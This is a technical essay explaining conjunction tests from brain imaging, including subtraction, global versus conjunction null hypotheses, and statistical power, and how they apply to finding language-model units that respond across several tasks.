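# Conjunction tests for model components that respond across several tasks

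## Why a response on one benchmark is not enough

A conjunction test checks statistically whether the same part of a system responds in all of several tasks. It comes from brain imaging, where researchers wanted to find regions involved in more than one mental activity, and people who study the insides of language models have started to use it. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It contains many thousands of small parts, and some become more active when the model works through a particular benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for measuring an ability. A part that becomes active on an arithmetic benchmark may help the model do arithmetic, or it may only respond to digits or to the layout of the questions. In the second case the part is called benchmark-specific, because its response is tied to features of one test set rather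 than to the ability.

### How researchers measure a unit's response

A component is any identifiable part of a network, such as a neuron, an attention head (which carries information from one position in the text to another), or one coordinate of a layer's output. A unit is the smallest kind of component, a single neuron or coordinate.

Recording a unit's activity is easier than recording from a brain. Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block outputs a list of numbers for every token, and each place in that list is a unit. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks that each output 4,096 numbers per token, so recording every block's output gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. To get one value per unit per text, researchers take the number at the last token or average over all the tokens.

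A component's activity on one benchmark means little alone, since the component may be active on everything. Researchers therefore use a contrast, which compares a component's activity on target stimuli with its activity on control stimuli. The targets require the function of interest, and the controls should resemble them in every way except that they don't require it. A fixed set of targets and controls used to pick out the components that respond to a function is called a localizer, another term borrowed from brain imaging.

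The usual summary of a contrast is a t-statistic, here in the version known as Welch's, which lets the two groups differ in spread:

t = (mean on targets − mean on controls) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

The s terms are the standard deviations of the unit's activity within each group, and the n terms are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 0.5 on 240 target texts and 0.3 on 240 control texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The denominator is √(1/240 + 1/240) ≈ 0.091, and t ≈ 2.19. With only 10 texts in each group and the same averages and standard deviations, the denominator rises to 0.447 and t falls to 0.45.

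To judge whether 2.19 is large, researchers start with a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. Here, that means the unit's average activity is the same for the two kinds of text. The p-value is the probability of getting a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is about 0.03 for t = 2.19 and about 0.66 for t = 0.45. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, but that threshold suits a single test. Even if none of the 131,072 units responded to the contrast, about 6,550 would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so anyone who tests every unit has to correct for the number of tests.

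### The language localizer

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this recipe to language models with stimuli that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. The targets were 240 twelve-word sentences, and the controls were 240 strings of twelve pronounceable non-words, such as "ot", "momp" and "vo". They cut each sequence to at most twelve tokens so that the two groups would have similar lengths, recorded every unit at the output of every block, computed Welch's t for each unit, and ranked the units. They called the top 1% the model's "language network", which is 1,310 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

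A top-1% rule selects 1,310 units whatever the stimuli are, even if no unit in the model responds to the contrast. The ranking therefore needs separate evidence, which the study got from ablation, replacing a component's activity (with zero, its mean, or its activity on another input) to see what the model loses. The study covered 18 models, none above 13 billion parameters, with 10 in each experiment. In Gemma 2B, ablating the top 0.125% of language units (46 units) cut accuracy on the grammar benchmark SyntaxGym from 80% to 38%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen units left it at 80%. Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy at 0.125% but fell from 80% to 54% at the full 1%, compared with 79% when random units were ablated. The effect was in the same direction in all ten models.

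The selected units also kept their preference for sentences over non-words on examples not used to select them, and they responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to sentences. The localizer therefore worked well for language.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers from neuroscience, and here the results were mixed. For reasoning they contrasted 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones, following work on the "multiple demand" network, a set of brain regions that become more active as tasks get harder. Ablating the top 1% of these units should hurt most on the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark. They saw that pattern clearly in three of ten models. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want, they contrasted 10 false-belief stories with 10 false-photograph stories. In a false-belief story somebody holds an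 outdated belief; in a false-photograph story a photograph, map or text is outdated. They then tested the ablated models on ToMi, a benchmark of computer-generated stories about people and moved objects. Three of the ten models give an idea of the spread, in percent correct on the false-belief questions:

| Model | No ablation | Top 1% theory-of-mind units ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
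| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79 | 64 | 70 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct | 51 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 82 | 77 | 47 |

Only Mistral behaves as the localizer's logic predicts, and ablating its chosen units has a modestly larger effect than ablating random ones. In Phi, the chosen units matter exactly as much as random ones. Both ablations also raised Phi's accuracy on true-belief questions from 86% to 97% or more, which looks more like a shift towards one kind of answer than the loss of a skill. In Qwen, the random units matter far more than the chosen ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues report finding specialised theory-of-mind units in some models but not in others. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) later tested both localizers on more benchmarks in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, and they doubt that the selected units are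 causally relevant at all.

Ten stories in each set is very few for ranking a hundred thousand units, so some of the problem may be noise, which more stories would reduce. The two sets also differ in more than one way, and that problem would remain however many stories were added.

### What else could drive a unit that responds to false-belief stories

One of the ten false-belief stories concerns the Garcia family, who leave a game because they expect rain to stop it and so miss the final score. One of the false-photograph stories concerns books from the early 1900s that record a country's prosperity just before a plague ruined it. By design, both stories contain an outdated record of the world. But only the Garcia story has characters and verbs of thinking. The family is "expecting" a postponement, and the test sentence has them "believing" a score. A unit that counts people or detects mental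 verbs would be more active on the Garcia story without representing anyone's belief.

Length could also explain a difference in response. It hardly matters for this pair, whose stories have 38 and 36 words, but if the target stories in some set were longer on the whole, a unit sensitive to position in the text would show a difference too. The answer format could also have an effect. Each story in this localizer ends with a statement, the options "True" and "False", and the correct answer, and the average over tokens includes all of these. The answer is "False" for the story about the Garcias and "True" for the one about the books. Unless the answers balance out across the set, a unit that responds to one of the two words will look like a theory-of-mind unit. Even if the format is perfectly balanced, the unit might respond more strongly to the target stories only when the model has to judge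 a statement, and not when it has to continue a story.

Researchers have checked some similar worries about the human brain. Dodell-Feder, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2011), in *fMRI item analysis in a theory of mind task*, scanned 62 people reading 20 false-belief and 20 false-photograph stories. They scored every story on 19 features, including the number of words, the number of people and the frequency of verbs such as "believe" and "want", and looked for the features that best predicted each region's response. In the temporo-parietal junction, the region that researchers most often link to theory of mind, the best predictor was whether the story was about a belief, which supports the localizer. In the precuneus, which the contrast between the two story types picks out just as reliably, the best predictor was the number of people, and the type of story added nothing once that number was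 in the model. In the right temporal pole, the best predictor was the number of words. The frequency of mental verbs was not in the final model for any region.

Dodell-Feder and colleagues warn against reading much into the precuneus result, because the number of people in a story was closely correlated with the type of story. With such predictors, their stepwise regression attributes the whole effect to whichever one explains slightly more of the variance. So the data fit a precuneus that tracks beliefs nearly as well as one that tracks people.

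### Why more stories do not help, and a different contrast does

A small model of a unit makes the difficulty exact. Let its activity on a story be

activity = baseline + b × (1 if the story describes a mental state, else 0) + c × (number of people) + noise

The contrast between false-belief and false-photograph stories then estimates b + c × (average difference in the number of people). Suppose a unit has b = 0 and c = 0.2, so it responds weakly to the number of people and not at all to mental states. If false-belief stories mention two people on average and false-photograph stories mention none, the expected difference is 0.4, regardless of the number of stories. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, t is about 0.9 for 10 stories per group, 4.4 for 240 and 8.9 for 1,000. Adding stories reduces the noise but not the confound, so the researcher becomes more confident in the false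 conclusion that the unit responds to mental states.

Using more items does protect against a different mistake, since an apparent effect may come entirely from one or two odd stories. Dodell-Feder and colleagues tested for this by treating the stories, as well as the readers, as a sample from a larger population. Six regions that had seemed to respond more strongly to false-belief stories, including the left temporal pole, no longer showed the effect. A t-test across texts in a language model already works this way, because its denominator is based on the spread between texts. Such a test supports generalising to other stories of the kind sampled. If every story of that kind includes people as well as beliefs, the result will also generalise for a unit that counts people. A researcher could estimate b and c separately by writing a different kind of story set, with one or five characters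 in both the false-belief stories and the matching false-photograph stories.

A more direct approach is to add a second contrast without the confound, as Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) did in *People thinking about thinking people*. Some of their colleagues had suggested that the temporo-parietal junction responds to the presence of a person and plays no part in reasoning about that person's mind. So they added stories about what people want (Susie's parents plan a birthday picnic and want ponies on the lawn) and stories that describe people only physically (Emily was always the tallest in her class). The presence of people alone cannot explain the results, because the region responded more to the stories about desires than to the physical descriptions of people, and no more to those descriptions than to descriptions of nonhuman things such as planets.

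The people-counting unit from the worked example would fail here. If the two sets of stories mention equally many people, the c term cancels, b is zero, and the expected difference is zero with 10 stories or with 10,000. A unit that responds to mental states in general would pass both contrasts. (A unit that responds to false beliefs and to no other mental state would fail the second, so a failure has more than one reading as well.)

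A unit that responds only to mental verbs would also pass both contrasts, because "believed" marks the false-belief stories and "wanted" marks the desire stories. The second contrast rules out a feature as the explanation only if its targets and controls do not differ in that feature. A unit might also pass the two contrasts for different reasons, responding to people in the first and to wording in the second.

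The natural next step is to add more tasks, each with different confounds, and to keep only the components that pass every time. The claim that a component shows an effect in task A and in task B, and so on for every task tested, is a conjunction, and *On Emergent Social World Models*, a 2026 study of theory of mind in language models, *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026)

 applies the idea by scoring each unit on its weakest contrast. What remains open is what a researcher has established when a component passes in every task: that it responds in all of them, that it responds in at least one, or that it does the same work in each.

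## Where the idea comes from: subtraction and conjunction in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers began requiring the same response in several contrasts in the 1990s, after they had problems with single contrasts. A scanner measures changes in blood flow or blood oxygen, which rise where neurons are busy, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A scan of one task means little alone, as does a unit's activity on one benchmark, so most early studies used subtraction: they scanned people doing a task, scanned them doing a second task that lacked one mental process, and subtracted the second image from the first. The contrast in a localizer is also a subtraction. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used the same method with reaction times in the 1860s.

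### What subtraction assumes

Suppose a researcher wants to find where the brain retrieves the names of objects. People name pictures of objects, then look at the same pictures and say "yes" to each. Both tasks involve seeing, recognising and speaking, so subtracting the brain activity in the second task from the activity in the first should leave only the activity for name retrieval. This follows only if adding name retrieval doesn't change the seeing, recognising and speaking, an assumption called pure insertion.

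Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction*, argued that the assumption is false of the brain, and they used object naming to show it. They varied object recognition and name retrieval separately, which gives four conditions instead of two. These invented numbers follow the pattern they reported in inferotemporal cortex, an area low in the temporal lobe that responds when people recognise objects:

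| | No name to retrieve | Name to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| No recognisable object | 10 | 10 |
| Recognisable object | 12 | 15 |

Retrieving a name adds nothing when there is no object and 3 when there is one. Two processes interact when the effect of one depends on the presence of the other. Here the size of the interaction is (15 − 12) − (10 − 10) = 3. A researcher who runs only the bottom row will conclude that the area retrieves names, and one who runs only the top row will conclude that it has no part in naming, although both have subtracted correctly. Friston and colleagues concluded that the area does take part in retrieving names during object naming, although name retrieval alone does not activate it. An equally good explanation of the numbers is that people recognise objects more thoroughly when they have to name them.

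A subtraction can also mislead if the control task suppresses activity in the area being studied. In an article from Case Western Reserve University, Anthony Jack and a colleague argue that analytic tasks suppress activity linked to empathy. If they are right, an area may seem to do extra work during mind-wandering simply because the suppression has eased.

Looking back in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price say their "first misconception" was to attribute the extra activity to the added process. Subtraction still has defenders. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports on JB, a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory, and concludes that subtraction works for short-term memory of speech sounds. It leaves open whether subtraction also works for processes such as understanding meaning. Pure insertion may therefore hold in some cases, but a single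 pair of tasks can't show whether it holds for them.

### Several pairs of tasks with one process in common

Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, proposed using two or more pairs of tasks. The pairs can differ from one another in many ways, but in every pair the target task involves the process of interest and the baseline does not. The baseline no longer has to match the target in everything else. One pair can also differ in visual processing and another in memory load, as long as no such additional difference is common to all the pairs. The researcher then attributes the activation common to every pair to the process of interest.

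In their own experiment, they studied phonological retrieval (finding the sound of a name) by having people name words, objects, letters and colours. Four areas were active for all four types of item: the left posterior basal temporal lobe (on the underside of the brain, towards the back), the left frontal operculum (a fold low in the frontal lobe), the left thalamus and the midline of the cerebellum.

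It helps to write down what each pair measures. For pair number k,

difference in pair k = P + I_k + E_k

P is the effect of the process itself, I_k is its interaction with whatever else the tasks in that pair involve, and E_k is the effect of anything else the baseline failed to match. With a single pair, the difference equals P only if I_k and E_k are both zero or cancel. A conjunction keeps a region when the total is above zero in every pair. Price and Friston claimed that this gives researchers more freedom in choosing baselines, because E_k need not be zero, and lets them drop the assumption of pure insertion, because I_k need not be zero either.

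The second claim is too strong. A region with P = 0 will still pass if I_k is positive in every pair, and this could easily have happened in the naming experiment. The words, objects, letters and colours were all presented visually, so if having to retrieve a name boosts visual recognition of any stimulus, a visual area will pass all four pairs without retrieving any names. The basal temporal result could be explained this way, because that region overlaps with inferotemporal cortex.

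Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, recommend a factorial design, which crosses the processes as in the table above so that the researcher can estimate the interaction directly. By 2011 Friston and Price included the absence of an interaction in their description of a cognitive conjunction, which makes the rule stricter. A region whose differences in four pairs are 3, 3, 3 and 3 passes, while one with 1, 2, 3 and 6 may fail even though it responds every time. But checking for equal differences could miss the interaction in the visual area, because it could be the same size in all four pairs. To detect it, the researcher needs a pair with nothing to look at, such as naming sounds.

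### The argument as three premises

The reasoning behind a cognitive conjunction needs three things to be true:

1. In every pair, the target task calls on the process of interest more than the baseline does.
2. No other difference between target and baseline is present in every pair.
3. A region that is active in every pair is active for the same reason each time.

People often carry out a process that the task doesn't require, and premise 1 then fails. In the Stroop task, for example, people find it harder to name the colour of a printed word when the word spells a different colour, because they read it anyway. Similarly, people asked only to look at a word may retrieve its sound. The difference between naming and looking then shrinks, and a region that does retrieve names may drop out of the conjunction, even if only one pair of tasks has this problem. This error hides general regions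 but doesn't create false ones, so it matters most for claims that no general region exists.

Failures of premise 2 are more dangerous, because they lead the researcher to identify the wrong regions. Difficulty is the obvious example. Naming a picture, a letter or a colour takes more effort than looking at it, so a region that responds to effort will show an effect in every pair, however many similar pairs are added. Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, offer a partial remedy for cases where the researcher knows which pairs share an unwanted effect. If two of five pairs involve extra eye movements, the researcher need only show an effect in at least three pairs, because eye movements cannot account for all three. This does not work for an effect like difficulty, which may be present in all five.

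Even if no single extra runs through all the pairs, a region with P = 0 can pass because of memory load in one pair and attention in the next. Premise 3 rules this out, and it is hard to defend for something as large as a brain area. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, argue that one cortical area can represent different things at different times. Henson (2005), in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?*, accepts the step from shared activity to shared function, but says that it requires a one-to-one mapping between functions and structures. (Two tasks can also activate the same area through different patterns of neurons.)

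The mapping can also fail in the opposite direction. *Modules and brain mapping* describes a patient who read poorly after damage to the left putamen, insula and parietal cortex together, and two patients with less extensive damage who could still read. Friston and Price infer that reading has two routes and that either one is enough. If some of a researcher's tasks used one route and the rest used the other, a conjunction would find neither.

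### Seven hard tasks and the multiple-demand network

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, looked for effects of difficulty, which are a nuisance in a study of naming. They wanted to know whether the multiple-demand network is one set of regions that responds to many kinds of demand, or several neighbouring regions that each respond to one kind. Forty people did a localizer task and one or more of six other tasks, each with an easy and a hard version.

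| Task | People | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sequence, then judge whether a given item was in it (the localizer) | 40 | Sentences | Non-words |
| Mental arithmetic | 13 | Add three numbers from 2 to 4 | Add three numbers from 6 to 8 |
| Remember places in a grid | 16 | Four places | Eight places |
| Remember digits written as words | 13 | Four digits | Eight digits |
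| Press the button for the odd digit out | 15 | Its position matches the button (100) | Its position does not match (212) |
| The same with words in place of digits | 14 | Position matches | Position does not match |
| Name the colour of the print (Stroop) | 14 | Words such as HUGE | Colour words such as BLUE, half of them in the wrong colour |

The localizer here reverses the language localizer, with non-words as the target condition and sentences as the control. Non-words count as the harder condition because people remember them less accurately (80.3% correct, against 84.5% for sentences).

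Fedorenko and colleagues searched 18 anatomical areas in each person, nine per hemisphere, and selected the voxels where the localizer contrast gave p < 0.001. They averaged the response of those voxels in the other tasks and tested, one task at a time, whether the hard version produced a larger response than the easy one. For the localizer contrast, they held back one run of scans so that they never chose voxels and tested them on the same data. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, also defend requiring a significant result in each contrast separately as the correct statistical test.

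Most of the 18 regions passed in six or all seven tasks. The weakest were the left anterior cingulate and the regions furthest forward on the side of the frontal lobes. To check whether the procedure would find generality anywhere it was applied, Fedorenko and colleagues also ran it on four areas outside the network, at the tips of the temporal lobes. It selected a few voxels there in just under half the participants, but those voxels showed no effect of difficulty in the held-back run or in any other task.

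The evidence for overlap in single voxels is weaker than it first looks. On average, 52% of the localizer's voxels also responded to difficulty in any one of the other tasks, at a looser threshold of p < 0.05. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that six tasks using separate parts of a region could each activate at most 17% of it, so the tasks must overlap with one another. That holds for someone who did all six, but the 40 people in the table did only about two of the other tasks each (85 in total). Two tasks that each activate 52% of a region could overlap in as little as 4% of it. Better evidence comes from 12 people who did the localizer, the arithmetic and the grid task. Whichever of the three tasks Fedorenko and colleagues used to choose the voxels, the chosen voxels responded to all three in much the same way.

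The hard versions all require more attention, and probably more monitoring of one's own performance, so what they share is still rather broad. Some simpler explanations fail. Button presses cannot explain the result, because people answered the Stroop task aloud. Eye movements cannot explain it either. The hard version of the grid task probably involved more of them, but the localizer and Stroop stimuli appeared at the centre of gaze. All seven tasks were visual, but *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* later compared visual tasks with auditory ones and found that the hard-minus-easy contrast gave almost identical activation for both. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) applied a conjunction of three contrasts to data from 449 people and found a core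 of ten areas in each hemisphere.

Jack's worry about suppression also applies here. Activity in the default mode network, another set of brain regions, falls during demanding tasks. A conjunction of seven easy-minus-hard contrasts would probably identify this network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that easy tasks need a process that hard tasks don't.

### Why it mattered to look at one person at a time

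Most earlier evidence for the multiple-demand network came from group averages. To average brains, researchers warp each one to fit a common template, but functional regions vary slightly in location from person to person, so averaging can create overlap that no individual has. Suppose that in five of ten people, task A activates one spot and task B activates another a few millimetres away, while in the other five the spots are reversed. The group average will show both spots responding to both tasks, even though each spot responds to only one task in any given person.

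This happened with Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, where many researchers believed that language and general problem-solving overlap. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, analysed each person separately and found separate subregions next to each other. Adding tasks does not solve the problem. *On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent network* reports a conjunction over nine very different tasks, but it uses group maps from nine separate studies, so it cannot distinguish a shared region from several neighbouring ones.

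Units within a single language model don't need to be aligned, because unit 2,017 in block 12 is the same unit for every text. The alignment problem returns when researchers pool several models, because there is no reason to expect unit 2,017 to do the same thing in two networks of identical design that started training from different random values. Researchers therefore have to compute the conjunction inside each model before they compare models. Averaging over a whole block can cause a smaller version of the problem inside one model, because the block may respond in both tasks even though no single unit responds in both.

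## An effect in at least one task, or in every task

Suppose a researcher runs three contrasts inside one language model, and one unit's t-statistics are 3.1, 2.4 and 0.6. Two tests from brain imaging use only the unit's minimum statistic, the weakest of its test statistics across the tasks, which here is 0.6. One test gives a p-value of 0.02 for the three tasks together and the other gives 0.27, because the tests have different null hypotheses.

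The p-values in this kind of work are usually one-sided, so they count only t-statistics at least as high as the observed one. Two-sided p-values also count those equally far below zero, so a unit could pass by being more active on the targets in one task and less active on them in the next, which few people would call the same response. The one-sided p-values for t-statistics of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.6 are about 0.001, 0.008 and 0.27.

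### The two null hypotheses

Each of the n tasks has its own simple null hypothesis. H₁ is the claim that the unit has no effect in task 1, H₂ that it has no effect in task 2, and so on. A researcher can combine these hypotheses in two ways.

- The global null is the hypothesis that H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ are all true, so the unit has no effect in any task. Rejecting it shows an effect in at least one task.
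- The conjunction null is the hypothesis that at least one of H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ is true, so the unit lacks an effect somewhere. Rejecting it shows an effect in every task.

A unit with real effects in two tasks out of three makes the global null false and the conjunction null true.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, match these hypotheses to two standard families of tests. The null hypothesis of a union–intersection test is the global null, that all the simple nulls hold (the "intersection"), and the alternative is that at least one effect exists (the "union"). The researcher takes the smallest p-value and corrects it for the number of tasks, because testing more tasks makes a small p-value more likely by chance. For the unit above, if the tests are independent, the corrected value is 1 − (1 − 0.001)³ ≈ 0.003,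 which is strong evidence of an effect in at least one task. An intersection–union test has the conjunction null as its null hypothesis and uses the largest p-value, which is 0.27 here, so there is no good evidence of an effect in all three tasks.

Both questions also arise in drug trials. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes a test for a treatment effect on at least one outcome, which uses the largest test statistic, and an intersection–union test for cases where a generic drug must be no worse than the original on every outcome.

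### The test of 1999

The p-value of 0.02 comes from a method that *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (Friston, Holmes and colleagues, 1999) proposed for combining results from several people. Each person's scan supplies one test, but the calculation is the same if each test comes from a different task.

If a unit has no effect in a task, its p-value there falls below any number c with probability c. If it has no effect in any of n tasks and the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply:

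P(all n p-values fall below c) = cⁿ

To keep this at 5%, the researcher sets cⁿ = 0.05. For three tasks, c is the cube root of 0.05, or 0.368, so a unit passes if its p-value is below 0.368 in each task. With many stimuli, this requires a t-statistic above about 0.34 in each task, compared with about 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. The unit with a minimum t-statistic of 0.6 passes, with a combined p-value of 0.274³ ≈ 0.02.

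The threshold gets looser as tasks are added. With five tasks, c is 0.549, which corresponds to a t-statistic of −0.12. A unit could therefore pass even if it were slightly less active on the targets than on the controls in all five tasks. It would be strange to report this as a response in five tasks, but the arithmetic is correct, because a unit with no effects would rarely score above −0.12 in all five.

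Friston and colleagues claimed that a conjunction analysis allows two inferences. The first, "that every subject studied activated", does not follow from a test of the global null. The second, that at least a certain proportion of the population would show the effect, can be sound but needs a different calculation. Suppose five randomly chosen people each show the effect at p < 0.05, and let g be the proportion of the population that has it. One person passes with probability at most g + 0.05 × (1 − g), and all five pass with at most the fifth power of that. If g were 0.52 or less, all five would pass less than 5% of the time. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that more than half the population has the effect, but only because each person passed at 0.05, rather than at the 0.549 that is enough to reject the global null with five people.

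The first claim may have seemed natural because the field defined a conjunction in terms of the observed statistics. *A test for a conjunction* (Worsley and Friston, 2000) defines it as the test statistic exceeding a fixed high threshold at the same place in two or more independent brain images. It is reasonable to infer that every effect is real when all the statistics are above 4, but not when the threshold is 0.34.

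### A unit with two real effects out of three

A unit may respond so strongly in tasks A and B that it is sure to pass there, but have no effect in task C. It then passes the whole test whenever its p-value in C falls below 0.368, which happens 36.8% of the time. If the researcher reads a pass as "responds in all three", the error rate for this unit is 36.8% rather than the nominal 5%. For a unit with such strong effects in nine of ten tasks and no effect in the tenth, the error rate is 74%.

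Correcting for the number of units reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the 131,072 units of Llama 3 8B, dividing 5% by the number of units means the combined p-value has to be below 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. A unit therefore passes if its p-value in each of the three tasks is below the cube root of that threshold, 0.0073. If 10,000 units have strong effects in exactly two of the tasks, about 73 of them will pass, although the correction is meant to make even one false pass unlikely.

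The cube-root threshold appears in *Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics* (2014), by Lehmann, Faber and colleagues. They recorded electrical brain activity in Bern, Osaka and Berlin from people with a first episode of schizophrenia and from healthy controls. They measured how closely activity was linked within each of 171 pairs of brain regions, in six frequency bands, and looked for links that differed between patients and controls in all three cities. They write that three independent tests are jointly significant if each one-sided p-value is below 0.368, and cite both the 1999 paper and Nichols and colleagues' criticism of it.

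In practice they used a stricter level, a combined p-value below 0.001, and by the cube-root rule this requires p < 0.1 in each city. (They give the corresponding single p-value as 10⁻⁵, which fits neither the rule nor their data.) Six links passed, and they describe these as the same in the three patient groups. One of the six was weaker in patients everywhere. Welch's t, recomputed from the published means and standard deviations for that link, is about 1.5 in Bern, 1.4 in Osaka and 1.6 in Berlin:

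| City | Controls: mean (number of people) | Patients: mean (number of people) | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | 0.488 (36) | 0.304 (9) | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Osaka | 0.514 (9) | 0.285 (9) | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Berlin | 0.621 (12) | 0.423 (12) | 1.6 | 0.07 |

None of these p-values is significant alone, but the cube of the largest is about 0.0009. When the other five links are recalculated in the same way, none reaches p < 0.05 in all three cities, though one comes close, with p ≈ 0.06 in Osaka. Six passes out of 1,026 comparisons is still more than the two or so expected by chance if patients and controls did not differ at all. The data therefore give some evidence of a difference in at least one city, but they do not show that any particular link differs in all three.

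### Why every test has to pass at the ordinary threshold

Nichols and colleagues defined a conjunction as a logical AND. To test for one, they kept the minimum statistic and compared it with the threshold for a single test. A unit passes if p < 0.05 in every task, and its p-value for the conjunction is the largest of its p-values for the individual tasks.

The proof is short. Suppose the conjunction null is true. Then there is at least one task, say task j, in which the unit has no effect. The unit cannot pass every test without passing test j, so

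P(it passes every test) ≤ P(it passes test j) ≤ 0.05

This argument holds however the tests are related to one another, and the researcher doesn't need to know which task is task j. Each extra task is one more test to pass, so adding tasks can't raise the false-positive rate, and the researcher doesn't need to correct for the number of tasks. The researcher must still correct for the number of units, and can do so by requiring p < 0.05/131,072 in every task.

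Brain-imaging researchers often compare two tasks with the same baseline. If tasks A and B share a baseline C, an unusually low measurement of C raises both A − C and B − C, so the two tests are not independent. The new rule did not require independence, so researchers could use it to combine such contrasts in a conjunction.

This table compares the two thresholds for three independent tests. It assumes that a real effect is strong enough to pass every time.

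| Tasks with a real effect | Global null | Conjunction null | Chance of passing with p < 0.368 in each task | Chance of passing with p < 0.05 in each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | 5% | 0.0125% |
| 1 | False | True | 13.6% | 0.25% |
| 2 | False | True | 36.8% | 5% |
| 3 | False | False | 100% | 100% |

The 1999 threshold holds the error rate to 5% only in the first row, where the global null is true. The ordinary threshold holds it to 5% or less in the first three rows, where the conjunction null is true. Winkler and colleagues note that this second test's error rate reaches 5% when exactly one effect is missing, and that the test becomes more conservative as more effects are missing.

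Researchers had used the older test for years because it was built into SPM, a software package for analysing brain scans. Nichols and colleagues surveyed recent imaging papers and found that researchers "very often" misinterpreted its results as evidence of an effect in every task. They also released a modification to SPM that prompts the user to choose which null hypothesis to assess, "Conjunction" or "Global".

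The confusion persisted even with that option available. In *Relationship between Speech Production and Perception in People Who Stutter* (2016), the researchers looked for brain areas where people who stutter differ from fluent speakers in two speech perception conditions and one speech production contrast. They report assessing the conjunction null and infer a difference in all three, but also write that "small minimum T-values can be highly significant". This is true under the global null, but under the conjunction null a small minimum T-value gives a large p-value, as in a single test. A reader can't tell from this description how strong the weakest of the three differences was.

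### What the stricter test costs

The 0.0125% in the table is 0.05³. A unit with no effect in any of three independent tasks passes the stricter test about once in 8,000 tries, although the researcher was prepared to accept one in 20. Being so far below the permitted error rate reduces the test's power, the probability of detecting a real effect.

Suppose a unit has a real effect in each of five tasks, and each test has 80% power, which researchers usually consider adequate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five are significant is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so a test that requires all five to be significant misses about two thirds of the units that respond in every task. The 1999 test would pass such a unit 98% of the time. But it would also pass a unit with effects in only four of the five tasks 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the stricter test, so some of its apparent power comes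 from accepting units it should exclude.

Because a conjunction test can have low power, a unit's failure to pass doesn't show that it is benchmark-specific. If 1,000 units truly respond in all five tasks, and each task's test independently detects 80% of them, about 800 will be significant in the first task, 640 in the first two, 512 in the first three, and 328 in all five. The count shrinks because the tests miss real effects, so the decline isn't evidence that few units are general.

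Using more stimuli restores the lost power. To have an 80% chance of passing all five tests, a unit needs about 95.6% power in each. Take a unit whose average activity on targets and controls differs by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the earlier t-test example. Raising its power from 80% to 95.6% takes about 560 texts of each kind per task instead of 310. With a correction for 131,072 units, it takes about 2,220 instead of 1,680, which is a smaller relative increase. In brain imaging, extra data require more hours in a scanner. Running another 500 texts through a language model takes very little compute, although somebody still has to write them and match them carefully. The loss of power is therefore a weaker objection to the strict test in language models than in brain imaging, where the dispute began.

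### Friston's reply

In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston and colleagues accept the central criticism. They let k be the number of real effects among n tests. The older test's null hypothesis is k = 0, so rejecting it shows only that k is greater than 0, and they agree that the test doesn't control the false-positive rate for the claim that k = n. They also agree that the procedure of Nichols and colleagues is valid, but they object that it is very conservative, especially once researchers correct for many voxels, and that researchers generally don't need to show that k = n.

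The first objection is right about the typical voxel or unit. If most units have no effect in any task, far fewer will pass falsely than the threshold allows. But the threshold has to protect against units with effects in only some of the tasks, since a conjunction is meant to exclude them. Such units may be common. A researcher who chooses three tasks because they all seem to involve reasoning about beliefs should expect many units that respond to something only two of them share.

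The second objection depends on a distinction between congruent and incongruent contrasts. Congruent contrasts test for the same treatment effect, for example when researchers repeat a comparison. Friston and colleagues say it is enough to show that k > 0 for these contrasts. Incongruent contrasts are used in cognitive conjunctions, where the tasks differ and may share unwanted effects.

Their position on congruent contrasts makes sense if the effects are either all present or all absent. Suppose a researcher splits 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words at random into three batches and runs the language localizer on each. A unit's true preference for sentences is the same in all three batches, so k is either 0 or 3. Ruling out 0 leaves only 3, so the global null and the conjunction null are the same hypothesis, and the strict test is needlessly conservative. If the expected t-statistic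 in each batch is 1, the unit passes the strict test about 2% of the time and the 1999 test about 42% of the time. Even in this case, though, the minimum statistic is not the best choice, because pooling the batches into one test gives a power of about 53%.

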